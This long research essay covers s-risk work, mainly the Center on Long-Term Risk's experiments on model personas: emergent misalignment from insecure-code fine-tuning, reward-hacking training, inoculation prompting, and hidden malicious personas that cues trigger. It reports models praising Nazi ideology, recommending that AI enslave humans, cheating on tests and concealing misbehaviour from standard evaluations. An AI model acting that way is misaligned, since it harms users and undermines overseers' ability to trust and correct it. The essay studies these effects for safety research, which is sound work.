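The Center on Long-Term Risk also runs experiments on language models, mainly to learn how they come to behave maliciously. It chose this work partly because AI companies and other researchers could judge the results.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* argues that if AI systems end up with bad goals, we should want them to be indifferent to us rather than malicious. An indifferent AI might kill everyone, but it would cause suffering only as a by-product or as a means to something else. A sadistic or spiteful AI would have a reason to create victims and keep them alive, much like a malevolent human ruler. The Center's earlier experiments dealt mainly with conflict, but the Center now also studies sadism, spitefulness and punitiveness, which could lead an AI to cause suffering even when it has no rival to threaten.

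The systems that worry the Center don't exist yet, and it thinks no single route to disaster is especially likely. It therefore looked for a subject that would matter in many scenarios, and chose personas. A persona is a stable pattern of character-like behaviour that a language model shows across many situations. Microsoft's Bing Chat, for example, briefly threatened its users and started arguments about the date.

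In the Center's account, a model that learns to predict human text also learns which traits tend to go together. Developers then train it to act as a helpful assistant, which strengthens one combination of traits. If later training strengthens a single trait of a nasty character, the model may start to show the character's other traits.

### Insecure code and malicious answers

The best evidence for this account comes from an experiment that researchers, including some from the Center, released in February 2025. *Nature* published an extended version as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw, without any warning to the user.

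The model learned to write insecure code, which it did more than 80% of the time on new tasks. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o score the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or recommended that AI enslave humans. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

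They also trained three kinds of comparison model. One learned from secure code, and another learned to comply with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. None became misaligned in the same way. The third comparison is the most informative because the code was identical and only the apparent intention behind it differed. Someone who secretly puts flaws into other people's programs is probably unpleasant in other ways, while a teacher who writes flawed examples on request probably isn't.

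Betley and colleagues got a similar result with nearly 15,000 number sequences from a model they had told to be evil. The sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911. The effect also appeared in a model that had never been trained as an assistant, so assistant training can't be the whole cause.

OpenAI researchers later found a pattern of internal activity in affected models that they called a "toxic persona" feature. It grew stronger with training on insecure code and then became active on questions unrelated to code. When OpenAI replicated the experiment, one model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona", according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's interview with Owain Evans, one of the original researchers.

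### Cheating and bad taste

The Center took part in two follow-ups. The first trained models on examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole in how its work is scored. For example, a model might write a program that passes the few tests it can see and fails on everything else. Training on these examples also produced broad misalignment, even when the tasks were harmless. Companies often train models by rewarding them for passing automatic tests, so a model that learned to cheat on those tests could become misaligned even though nobody had given it a bad example.

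The second follow-up used training data that contained no misbehaviour. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff noticed that misaligned models tended to express unpopular tastes in art and music. To test whether training a model to express such tastes would make it misaligned, he trained GPT-4.1 to express, for example, a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave misaligned answers to the original questions 15.9% of the time. Training on popular tastes had much less effect, and a model from Alibaba showed the same pattern.

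A reader asked whether Woodruff's model had become evil or just contrarian, since praising a dictator is unpopular as well as wicked. Another replied that tests of this kind often ask for practical advice and count dangerous advice as misaligned, and that a taste for unpopular opinions wouldn't explain dangerous advice. Neither had checked the individual answers. The first reader suggested asking the model about views that are unpopular but kind, which would help separate the two explanations. The difference matters for s-risks because a contrarian AI has no particular reason to make anyone suffer.

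### Inoculation prompting

The Center's researchers then looked for a way to prevent this spread from one trait to others. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrate their method with training data in which every answer is in Spanish and in capital letters. Suppose a developer wants the model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish:

1. The developer adds the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and leaves the answers unchanged.
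2. The developer fine-tunes the model on these examples as usual.
3. When people use the model, the developer leaves the instruction out.

The resulting model answers in English, often in capitals. In a test on a small Alibaba model, it did so 35% or 75% of the time, depending on the prompt, compared with 1% or 2% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Tan and colleagues think this works because fine-tuning changes a model most when the model rates the training answers as unlikely. If an instruction already calls for Spanish, a Spanish answer is likely, so training on it does little to make the model speak Spanish everywhere. In line with this, instructions that didn't describe the unwanted trait gave no protection. The researchers also taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, which it could do only because of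 what the model had learned about Bob.

To prevent emergent misalignment, researchers trained models under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This almost eliminated misaligned answers after training on insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular tastes. The models kept the narrow habits they were trained on, and still wrote insecure code, cheated or liked strange music.

In the same month, researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and elsewhere published the same idea in *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025). They tested it on cheating in code, flattery in mathematics, a misleading shortcut in rating restaurant reviews, and abusive replies on Reddit. It reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four, mostly with little loss of the skill they wanted to teach. Instructions that drew out more of the behaviour before training tended to protect better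 against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they checked. In the fifth, the starting model didn't follow instructions well enough for the check to work.

Inoculation is sensitive to wording. In the flattery experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation also made the model more willing to misbehave when asked.

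Anthropic later used the technique on its production models. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that Anthropic did this during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, and found that the technique substantially reduced emergent misalignment.

### Misbehaviour that standard tests miss

Dubiński and colleagues, one of whom works at the Center, also found a serious limitation in several treatments that appear to cure emergent misalignment. The treated models still misbehave when a question resembles their training data. To test this, they added cues to the standard questions, such as mentioning a fishing trip, asking for the answer in a programming format, or describing the task as preparation for a class.

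| Training | Misaligned answers without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for poisonous fish dishes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code that the user had asked for | near 0% | 7.1% |

OpenAI researchers had earlier reported that emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the training data was insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues still found it at 5% when they used the programming cue. The last row also qualifies the original experiment's finding that requested insecure code looked harmless, although in GPT-4o the same cue produced only 0.3% misaligned answers.

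Inoculation had a similar problem. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless personal facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When a question used the same unusual format as the 90 facts, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. They then inoculated it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten attempts, the Hitler persona almost disappeared from tests without an instruction. When the researchers put the instruction back, the rate rose to nearly 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often triggered the persona.

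These treatments can still be worth using. After 10,000 harmless chats, fewer than one in 200 answers were misaligned, even with the cue. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 still gave misaligned answers under the original instruction after inoculation, 21.6% of the time if it had learned from another model's answers and 11.6% if it had learned from its own. Reinforcement learning also uses a model's own answers, so the lower figure probably better reflects how companies train models. But a developer who sees no malicious answers on the standard questions can't conclude that the malicious persona is gone.

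### What 2026 research adds about causes

Some researchers now try to predict or control a model's persona using its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) identified directions in the activations that correspond to different characters, and used them to study how to keep a model in its default assistant persona. Earlier work had shown that adding or subtracting similar directions can raise or lower emergent misalignment.

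Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on a test question before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. If this holds up, developers could look for weak points before fine-tuning a model. The same researchers tried different training schedules, hoping to find one that taught the narrow task equally well but kept the model better aligned, and found no strong example. Betley and colleagues had already concluded that stopping training early was unlikely to solve the problem. Researchers can measure and partly steer malicious personas, but they can't yet predict which training data will produce one.

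### Does competition make models spiteful?

Emergent misalignment covers many kinds of bad behaviour, most of which have little to do with s-risks. Spite is closer to the Center's main concern. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, an earlier post from the Center, defines an agent as spiteful if, at least sometimes, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. The post lists several ways training could produce spite. A reputation for spite might make an AI's threats more believable and get it better deals, or an AI might copy vengeful behaviour from people. Training might also directly reward harming others, as in a constant-sum game.

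In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same number. If the total is 10, a player who gets 7 leaves 3 for the opponent. Training on such a game can't distinguish a selfish model, which maximises its own payoff, from a spiteful one, which minimises its opponent's, because the same move always does both. The difference appears only in other situations. If the choice were between 5 points each and 4 points for itself with none for the other player, a selfish model would take the first and a spiteful one might take the second.

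The Center on Long-Term Risk has investigated whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games makes language models spiteful. It had not published the results by December 2025, and none seem to have appeared since. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans describe the closest published experiment in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*. They rewarded a model for its own payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying a partner who cooperates. The model learned to betray a cooperative partner and then behaved more selfishly in unrelated tests, such as deciding how much to share.

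This is good evidence that training on a game can change a model's general attitude to others. But it is weak evidence about spite, because the Prisoner's Dilemma isn't constant-sum and a selfish player doesn't sacrifice any of their own payoff to hurt others.

### Would others have found this anyway?

The experiments have influenced people outside the s-risk field, including researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. How much credit the Center deserves depends on what would have happened without it.

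Anthropic would very probably have had inoculation prompting at about the same time without the Center. One of the two teams included Anthropic staff, and both teams were already testing the idea when they found out about each other. Tan then suggested the name that both adopted.

Emergent misalignment is harder to judge. Companies often fine-tune models, so someone would probably have noticed it eventually. But developers had been fine-tuning models for years before anyone described the effect, and it surprised even researchers in the field. The Center was one of several partners in the discovery, so it can claim only part of the credit for however many months the group saved.

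Even a few months could matter. Suppose the Center makes a safeguard available six months early, and there is a 10% chance that a company trains the first AI capable of causing an s-risk during those months. In that 10% of cases, the AI has a safeguard that it would otherwise have lacked. In the other 90%, the head start makes no difference to that AI. (Both numbers are invented.)

The Center is more likely to contribute where companies have little reason to look. A company loses customers if its chatbot praises Nazis or cheats at programming, so it will pay for research on those problems. It has much less reason to find out whether a model would give up points to hurt a rival. Research on that question is also the part of the programme with the fewest public results so far. Warncke, Riché and Tan (2026) published a list of further projects in *Concrete Research Ideas on AI Personas* to attract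 collaborators, and warned that they had not looked hard for flaws in most of them.

### Will powerful AI resemble today's models?

In *A Case for Model Persona Research*, the Center on Long-Term Risk admits that its research on model personas is "a bit of a bet" and gives several reasons it might fail. A very capable AI might have goals that fully determine its behaviour, leaving little room for a persona to affect it. Strong training pressure might also produce the same tendencies whatever persona a model started with. Or a model's persona might become so alien that human ideas about character no longer help us predict what the model will do.

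The trend in the experiments supports the Center's position. Emergent misalignment was nearly absent in models weaker than GPT-4o and most common in GPT-4.1. Other researchers found that it generally increased with model size, except in one family of models. So it doesn't seem to disappear as models improve. But GPT-4.1 is far behind the best models of late 2026, and a trend across a few related models is a poor basis for predicting how systems built differently will behave.

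Reinforcement learning is the most obvious difference. The Center thinks its account of the assistant as a mixture of characters from human text fits instruction training better than it fits reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. One reader of its case argued that a large amount of this reinforcement learning pushes a model towards a central character of its own that no text describes. If so, the risk of malice may come mostly from the tasks that companies reward, and experiments on competitive games would be more relevant than experiments on insecure code.

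*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* identifies two things that researchers also have to predict if work on early training is to affect the final goals of an AI that escapes human control: which tendencies a given kind of training produces, and which lasting goals form out of those tendencies. Emergent misalignment is some evidence that the first prediction is difficult, since the people who discovered it didn't expect it. Nobody has tested the second on a system with goals as stable as those that could cause a lock-in.

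### Do fewer malicious answers mean a lower s-risk?

Preventing malice in AI is as sound an aim as keeping sadists out of power. It could backfire if rivals offer worse deals to an AI that seems less spiteful. The Center's post on spite treats this as a fairly small worry, because rivals may not be able to tell how spiteful an AI is. The work also matters most if the AI already has bad goals, and in that case a worse deal for it would be a small loss.

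It is much less clear that the experiments measure progress towards this aim. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and without a goal, and warn that their tests may not predict whether a model can do practical harm. To cause an s-risk through malice, an AI would have to want others to suffer, keep wanting it for a long time and act on it despite some disadvantage to itself. The tests may not show whether a model has such a wish, since it could recommend enslaving humanity in one answer in five without having the wish, or have it and still get a perfect score because no test question triggered it.

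Inoculation is a good example of the difficulty. Yudkowsky wanted AI designs to stay far from any that would cause torment, and an inoculated model that is one unlucky prompt away from a malicious persona is still close to such a design. But models learn about cruelty from ordinary human text whether or not anyone inoculates them. If an AI's everyday behaviour shapes the goals it ends up with, a technique that makes the cruel persona rare in everyday use could still reduce the danger.

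Researchers could get better evidence by repeatedly giving models the chance to hurt someone when doing so would leave the model worse off, during long tasks and with many different cues. If inoculation made models take that chance less often, that would be much better evidence of a lower s-risk than fewer offensive answers to eight questions.

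## Whether expertise helps when there is little feedback

Researchers have to rely on judgement where no experiment can show whether a technique lowers the chance of an s-risk. Specialists judge better than outsiders in chess and accounting, but not in picking shares, so years spent on a subject don't guarantee good judgement about it.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein both spent much of their careers studying intuition. Kahneman ran experiments in which people's intuitions turned out to be wrong, while Klein studied people with excellent intuitions, such as commanders of firefighting crews. After comparing their views for several years, they reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they agreed on most of the important issues.

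In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argue that an expert's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must contain cues that reliably go with particular outcomes, and the expert must have long practice at reading those cues, with quick, unambiguous feedback.

Nurses who care for newborn babies meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found a set of cues, some of which were new to the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults.

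Picking shares does not meet the regularity condition, because the price of a share already reflects any useful public information about it. In a skyscraper with unexpected structural damage, there may be signs that the building will collapse, but firefighters have never had the chance to learn them.

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. One early twentieth-century physician often correctly predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. Environments where people learn the wrong lesson from feedback in this way are called "wicked".

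James Shanteau reviewed the evidence on many occupations in 1992 and found real skill among test pilots, livestock judges and mathematicians, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. Physicians, nurses and auditors were on both lists, because people can be expert at one part of a job and not at another. An auditor may be very good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the norm. Experts can't easily sense where their skill ends, since confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than on how good it is.

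The points above concern intuition. Much s-risk research consists of written arguments, so readers can assess the reasons instead of trusting a hunch. But someone still has to judge how plausible the premises are and how much weight each consideration gets, and for s-risks those judgments are mostly intuitive.

### Four kinds of s-risk work

Proving theorems about bargaining meets both conditions, because a wrong step eventually contradicts something else and other people can find it. But skill at proving theorems doesn't extend to judging their assumptions. Someone who has proved ten theorems about AI systems that can read each other's programs may have no special insight into whether real systems will be able to do so, because that is not a mathematical question.

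Researchers who experiment on language models also get plenty of practice. They can train a model, test it and try again many times a year, gradually learning what tends to work. Their feedback can still mislead them. For example, several treatments for emergent misalignment looked like cures when researchers tested them with the standard questions. Researchers caught this by designing better tests, which is a good sign about the field, but they could do so only because they had a model that still misbehaved and could test it.

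Strategy includes choosing projects, deciding whom to approach and judging when to act. Within a year or two, strategists may learn whether an AI company has adopted their proposal or whether other researchers are using their results, but not whether any of this made an s-risk less likely. The environment could easily be wicked, because a strategist whose ideas attract money and citations will probably grow more confident, even though they have learned only that the ideas are persuasive.

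Even perfect feedback would come too slowly to show which strategists are good. Suppose a good strategist makes the right choice 60% of the time and a poor one 50% of the time. After ten major decisions, the good one has a 63% chance of being right at least six times, and the poor one has a 38% chance. Telling them apart fairly reliably would take about 150 decisions, and a small field may face only a few major ones in a decade.

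Predicting an action's effects on the far future meets neither condition. Kahneman and Klein call even long-term political forecasting "simply impossible". That is a little too strong, given how well the nuclear specialists did in Tetlock's study. But those specialists had earlier cases to learn from, and nobody has seen an s-risk happen. A specialist's gut feeling about the year 3000 therefore deserves no more weight than any other well-informed person's, even if the specialist knows more of the arguments.

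In other fields where experts judge badly, simple statistical rules often do better. A review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, found that rules were more accurate than human judges in about half of them and less accurate in only eight. Rules do better mainly because they treat similar cases alike. But building a rule requires a measurable outcome and many similar past cases, and s-risk researchers have neither.

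In Klein's "premortem", members of a team imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and take two minutes to write down why. This brings out doubts that people tend to keep to themselves once an organisation has committed to a plan. It could help s-risk researchers find ways a project might backfire, but it can't show how likely each one is.

### Alignment researchers or s-risk specialists?

Gloor, one of the early s-risk researchers, doubts that his group was the best suited to the work. Its members' moral views made them unusually motivated, but they had not joined because of their skill at designing safeguards. Designing the safeguards Gloor finds most promising requires understanding how advanced AI systems work and are trained, which s-risk researchers had mostly not specialised in.

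He thinks some alignment researchers may be better placed, specifically those who also think regularly about strategy, such as how the future might unfold and how their work would affect it, rather than focusing only on a single technical problem. He asks them to give s-risks some of their attention, mainly by watching for promising interventions, and warns them not to assume that existing s-risk groups have everything covered.

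Being better at s-risk research is not the same as having a comparative advantage in it, which depends on what else a person could be doing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are two people's possible achievements in a year:

| | Progress on alignment | or progress on s-risks |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher | 8 | 4 |
| S-risk specialist | 2 | 3 |

The alignment researcher is better at both kinds of work, but gives up two units of progress on alignment for each unit of progress on s-risks. The specialist gives up only two-thirds of a unit. If the two kinds of progress are equally valuable, the specialist should work on s-risks and the alignment researcher on alignment. If a unit of progress on s-risks is worth more than two units on alignment, both should work on s-risks.

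Gloor accepts that these drawbacks matter, but they are small for the limited help he asks for. An alignment researcher who already understands a training method can ask whether it might produce a vengeful AI without giving up a year of other work. The case for this kind of help is much stronger than the case for moving alignment researchers to s-risks full-time.

Daniel's 2017 talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk contains the best case for dedicated specialists. Some measures reduce s-risks but do almost nothing to prevent extinction, so people worried about extinction have little reason to look for them. His deliberately artificial example is an AI that always shuts down after a thousand years. It could kill everyone before shutting down, but it couldn't cause suffering that lasts for a million years. Existing research wasn't designed to reduce s-risks, so Daniel expected there might be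 easy discoveries left.

Surrogate goals fit his description well. The idea came from an s-risk researcher, and someone whose only aim was to keep humans in control of AI would have had less reason to think of it. But the Center's best-known experimental result, emergent misalignment, came from a collaboration with other AI safety researchers. Specialists seem most useful for raising questions that others wouldn't ask, and people with deeper technical skills may often be better at answering them. Neither group has had the feedback on strategy that would show which is better at it.

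### The record of the Center on Long-Term Risk

Gloor's complaint about missing technical skills applies less to the Center on Long-Term Risk now than it once did. Volunteers founded the Center in July 2013, and it spent only $28,422 in 2014, according to its *Transparency* page. By 2017 it was called the Foundational Research Institute, and Daniel knew of no other organisation in effective altruism that focused explicitly on s-risks. It was part of a Swiss charity until the end of 2021, when its work moved to an independent British one. A funding shortfall left it with a much smaller budget in 2023 than in 2022.

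For many years, conflict was a major subject of research at the Center on Long-Term Risk. In its plans for 2025, the Center decided to put most of its research effort into an "externally legible empirical agenda", meaning experiments on language models that outsiders could judge. Many promising technical interventions would have to go through AI companies, government AI safety institutes and the wider AI safety community, so the Center wanted expertise and working relationships there. It hoped to be known as a leader in one relevant area by the end of 2025.

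The Center considered three candidates: personas, long interactions between several AI systems, and AI assistants for strategy research. It planned to choose based on tractability, fit with the team and opportunities for collaboration, and it settled on personas.

This was a sensible response to the lack of feedback, because it moved researchers into work they could get better at. The risk is that they choose questions because the answers are easy to judge, rather than choosing the questions that matter most for s-risks. Skill at predicting what fine-tuning does to a model also won't necessarily make anyone a better strategist. The Center kept some people on strategy, but its staff now get most of their practice running experiments.

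The new agenda quickly led to results that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic built on, during a difficult year for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. Tristan Cook took over as managing director and Mia Taylor as research director, but Taylor left in August. Cook stayed on, with Niels Warncke leading the experiments. The organisation also says staff departures in 2024 and 2025 forced it to scale back its work building a community of people interested in s-risks. Losing staff is especially damaging when much of what they know is unpublished.

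In December 2025 the Center was trying to raise $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget and keep a year's spending in reserve. It wanted to hire one to three experimental researchers, one researcher on strategic readiness and a community coordinator, and to buy more computing. A year later, it doesn't seem to have published whether it raised the money or filled the posts. Its transparency page, updated in October 2026, lists budgets only up to 2025. The Center complained last summer about limited capacity, which suggests that it is still short of people.

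The Center's record is good evidence that a small group of specialists can do useful research where feedback is available, but weak evidence about whether anyone can find interventions that reliably reduce s-risks. The Center hasn't publicly identified one that it considers safe to carry out, but this could be because none exists or because a few people had too little time and money to find one. Donors' reluctance to fund more of this work doesn't settle the matter either, because some may have judged it hopeless while others may care less about suffering in the far future.

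### AI systems as researchers

A field that is short of researchers could benefit enormously from automated ones. In its 2025 plans, the Center on Long-Term Risk saw this as one plausible route to impact. It expected AI companies to build excellent automated research engineers for their own use, and thought that assistants that could contribute to conceptual and strategic research would be more neglected.

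The first half of that forecast is coming true. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that the success rate of OpenAI's agents working without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports a 58% success rate for analysis.

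Anthropic reports a similar trend. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

Some of these gains may come from people choosing more suitable tasks to delegate, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) points out. Anthropic's figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. But METR, an outside non-profit that tests AI systems, also found a large effect. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and that AI use probably explained most of the speed-up.

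These measurements mostly cover work that someone can check. In September OpenAI counted successes only on tasks where it could find out what had happened, and METR's estimate is for well-defined tasks. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote. Researchers interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' judgement and credited people with all the main ideas they named behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

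That could change soon. Researchers said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights about the early stage of training for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. AI systems are therefore starting to help choose what to try, as well as helping with the work that follows.

Researchers can test an idea about training by training a model, but they have no such test for the claim that campaigning for digital minds will reduce suffering over the next thousand years. In mathematics, too, errors can be found quickly. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October and withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. An AI strategist who mistakes a harmful intervention for a helpful one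 also makes a sign error, but people might never discover it.

The same two conditions apply to AI systems as to human experts. If developers train a system on people's ratings of strategic essays, it will learn to write essays that people rate highly, which is useful only as far as the raters can recognize good strategy. AI systems can still search for objections to a plan, check the mathematics behind it and forecast intermediate steps that people can score, such as whether a company will adopt a safeguard within a year. But a strategist can't learn from any of this how to weigh a remote benefit against a remote harm.

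As an invented example, suppose 40% of the work in an s-risk project is checkable and AI makes that part ten times faster, while the other 60% takes as long as before. The project then takes 64% of its former time, so research is about 1.6 times as fast. If AI development itself becomes 1.9 times as fast, s-risk researchers will finish less work before the systems they worry about arrive, even though they get more done each year.

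Small charities may also struggle to pay for the same help. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day in October. At that rate, the $400,000 the Center was seeking would cover one person's use for about 167 days.

### Waiting until advanced AI takes shape

If good judgement needs evidence that doesn't exist yet, s-risk researchers might do better to wait for it.

Suppose a project has a 55% chance of preventing an amount of suffering S and a 45% chance of adding the same amount. Carrying it out now prevents 0.1S on average. If researchers first learned which is the case, they would go ahead only when the project helps, so waiting would prevent an average of 0.55S multiplied by the chance that it isn't too late by then. Waiting is better if that chance is above 18%. If the researchers have only an even chance of learning the answer, and otherwise carry out the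 project anyway, the chance that it isn't too late has to be above 31%.

If a project is 90% likely to help, acting now is worth 0.8S, and waiting is better only if the chance of still being in time is above 89%. So the case for waiting is strong for broad campaigns that could easily backfire, but weak for projects that almost certainly help, such as background checks for people in powerful positions.

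The time available may be short. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026) reports that METR saw no evidence of any major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. If AI does more and more of the work of building its successors, people might learn what the most dangerous systems look like only months before losing the chance to change them.

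Expertise also takes years to develop. Chess masters need an estimated 10,000 hours of practice, or about five years of full-time work. If everyone left the field until the right moment, hardly anyone would have the expertise to recognise it. Working on current models gives researchers some of the practice they need, if future systems are similar enough for the lessons to carry over.

The strategic readiness programme at the Center on Long-Term Risk is an attempt to prepare without acting too soon. It includes "nearcasting", which means working out what could happen if very powerful AI arrived soon in a world much like today's. This gives strategists something close to feedback, because they can compare each step of a scenario with events as they happen. If their scenarios are repeatedly wrong about the year ahead, they will at least know not to trust the later stages.

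Waiting is also reasonable for some technical work. If AI systems can soon prove most theorems about bargaining in an afternoon, paying people to prove them now achieves little, unless a company needs the result before then. It makes more sense for people to work out which assumptions to use in those theorems, since AI systems have shown much less skill at that and mistakes in the assumptions are harder to notice.

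## Comparing s-risk work with measurable problems

In December 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk was trying to raise $400,000, which could also have bought mosquito nets or paid for campaigns to get hens out of cages. Charities in both fields can count much of what a donation achieves, so they are a good standard for judging whether s-risk research is worth its cost.

### What a dollar buys elsewhere

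In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for the Against Malaria Foundation to supply nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that the nets will prevent about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. The grant pays for 92 million nets, but GiveWell counts only 46 million as additional, mainly because another funder would otherwise have bought some.

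The evidence behind this estimate is unusually good. GiveWell relies mainly on a review of 23 randomised trials, and its *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* also reports two checks on earlier net campaigns in the same country. A national survey found that malaria infections had fallen by close to the amount GiveWell had predicted, and interviews with households confirmed the records of who had received nets.

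Even so, the estimate is imprecise. GiveWell's best guess is that the grant is 16 times as cost-effective as its standard benchmark, but the middle half of its estimates runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times, and 5.4 is below the 6 times it normally requires. One of its main worries is that other funders will spend less on malaria because GiveWell is spending so much. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* estimates that preventing a death costs roughly $3,000 to $8,000 across the places where GiveWell supports nets.

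Corporate campaigns press food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, or to buy meat from chickens kept in better conditions. Animal Charity Evaluators' *The Humane League* estimates that, per dollar, one large campaign group helps about 11 hens through its work on cages and about 46 meat chickens through its other main programme. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Animal Welfare Observatory* estimates that a group in Spain helps eight hens and 48 meat chickens per dollar. The evaluator calls all these numbers highly uncertain.

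The Humane League's own estimate is lower. Its *Cost-effectiveness of THL's corporate cage-free campaigns* estimates that the group spared about two hens from cages for each dollar it spent between 2015 and 2024. The group multiplied the number of hens that companies had promised to help by the share of those promises the companies had kept, reduced the result to allow for other groups' work, and divided by its costs. Much of the gap arises because other evaluators assume that campaigns bring forward a change that would have happened anyway, and multiply the number of hens by the years gained, while the Humane League counts each hen once. It has not published the underlying data, so outsiders can't check the calculation.

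Rethink Priorities' *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar* gives a wider range than GiveWell does. It covers only the direct, short-term effects of past campaigns and doesn't estimate what another dollar would achieve now.

At these rates, a donor who gives the Center $400,000 could instead have prevented about 97 deaths from malaria or, by the Humane League's cautious count, gotten 800,000 hens out of cages.

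Comparing hens with children requires a common unit. Health economists use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. *Cost-effectiveness of corporate campaigns for chicken welfare*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that GiveWell's top charities avert about 0.01 DALYs per dollar and that the chicken campaigns avert 1.6 to 4.6, which would make the campaigns 160 to 460 times as effective. But the campaign estimates are 11% to 31% of the same writer's previous ones, after changes that included cutting the assumed intensity of one grade of pain to a tenth of its former value. People can count hens, but they have to guess how much a hen suffers, much as s-risk researchers do with digital minds.

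### The break-even condition

Suppose a measurable charity prevents b units of suffering per dollar, where one unit is a year of severe suffering. An s-risk project costs C dollars and lowers the probability of an outcome containing S units by Δp. The charity would prevent bC units with the same money and the project prevents Δp × S on average, so the project is better if:

Δp > bC / S

To get a value for b, suppose a dollar spares hens ten years in cages, and that each of those years counts as a hundredth of a unit. Then b is 0.1. If C is $1 million and S is 10^15, the project has to lower the probability by more than 0.1 × 10^6 / 10^15, or one in ten billion. (The weight for hens and the size of S are invented.)

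The required reduction depends mostly on S:

| Suffering at stake (S) | Reduction in probability that $1 million has to buy |
|---|---|
| 10^9 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10^12 | 1 in 10 million |
| 10^15 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10^25 | 1 in 10^20 |

Two people who disagree about hens might choose values of b that differ by a factor of 100, but their values of S could easily differ by a factor of ten billion, and nobody has data that would reduce that second difference.

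A reduction of one in ten billion is easy to achieve if the work can only help. Under the box model's pessimistic assumptions, 300 researcher-years would remove 0.24% of an s-risk that has a 1% probability. If $1 million pays for ten researcher-years, it would proportionally reduce the probability by about one in 1.25 million, which is 8,000 times the required reduction.

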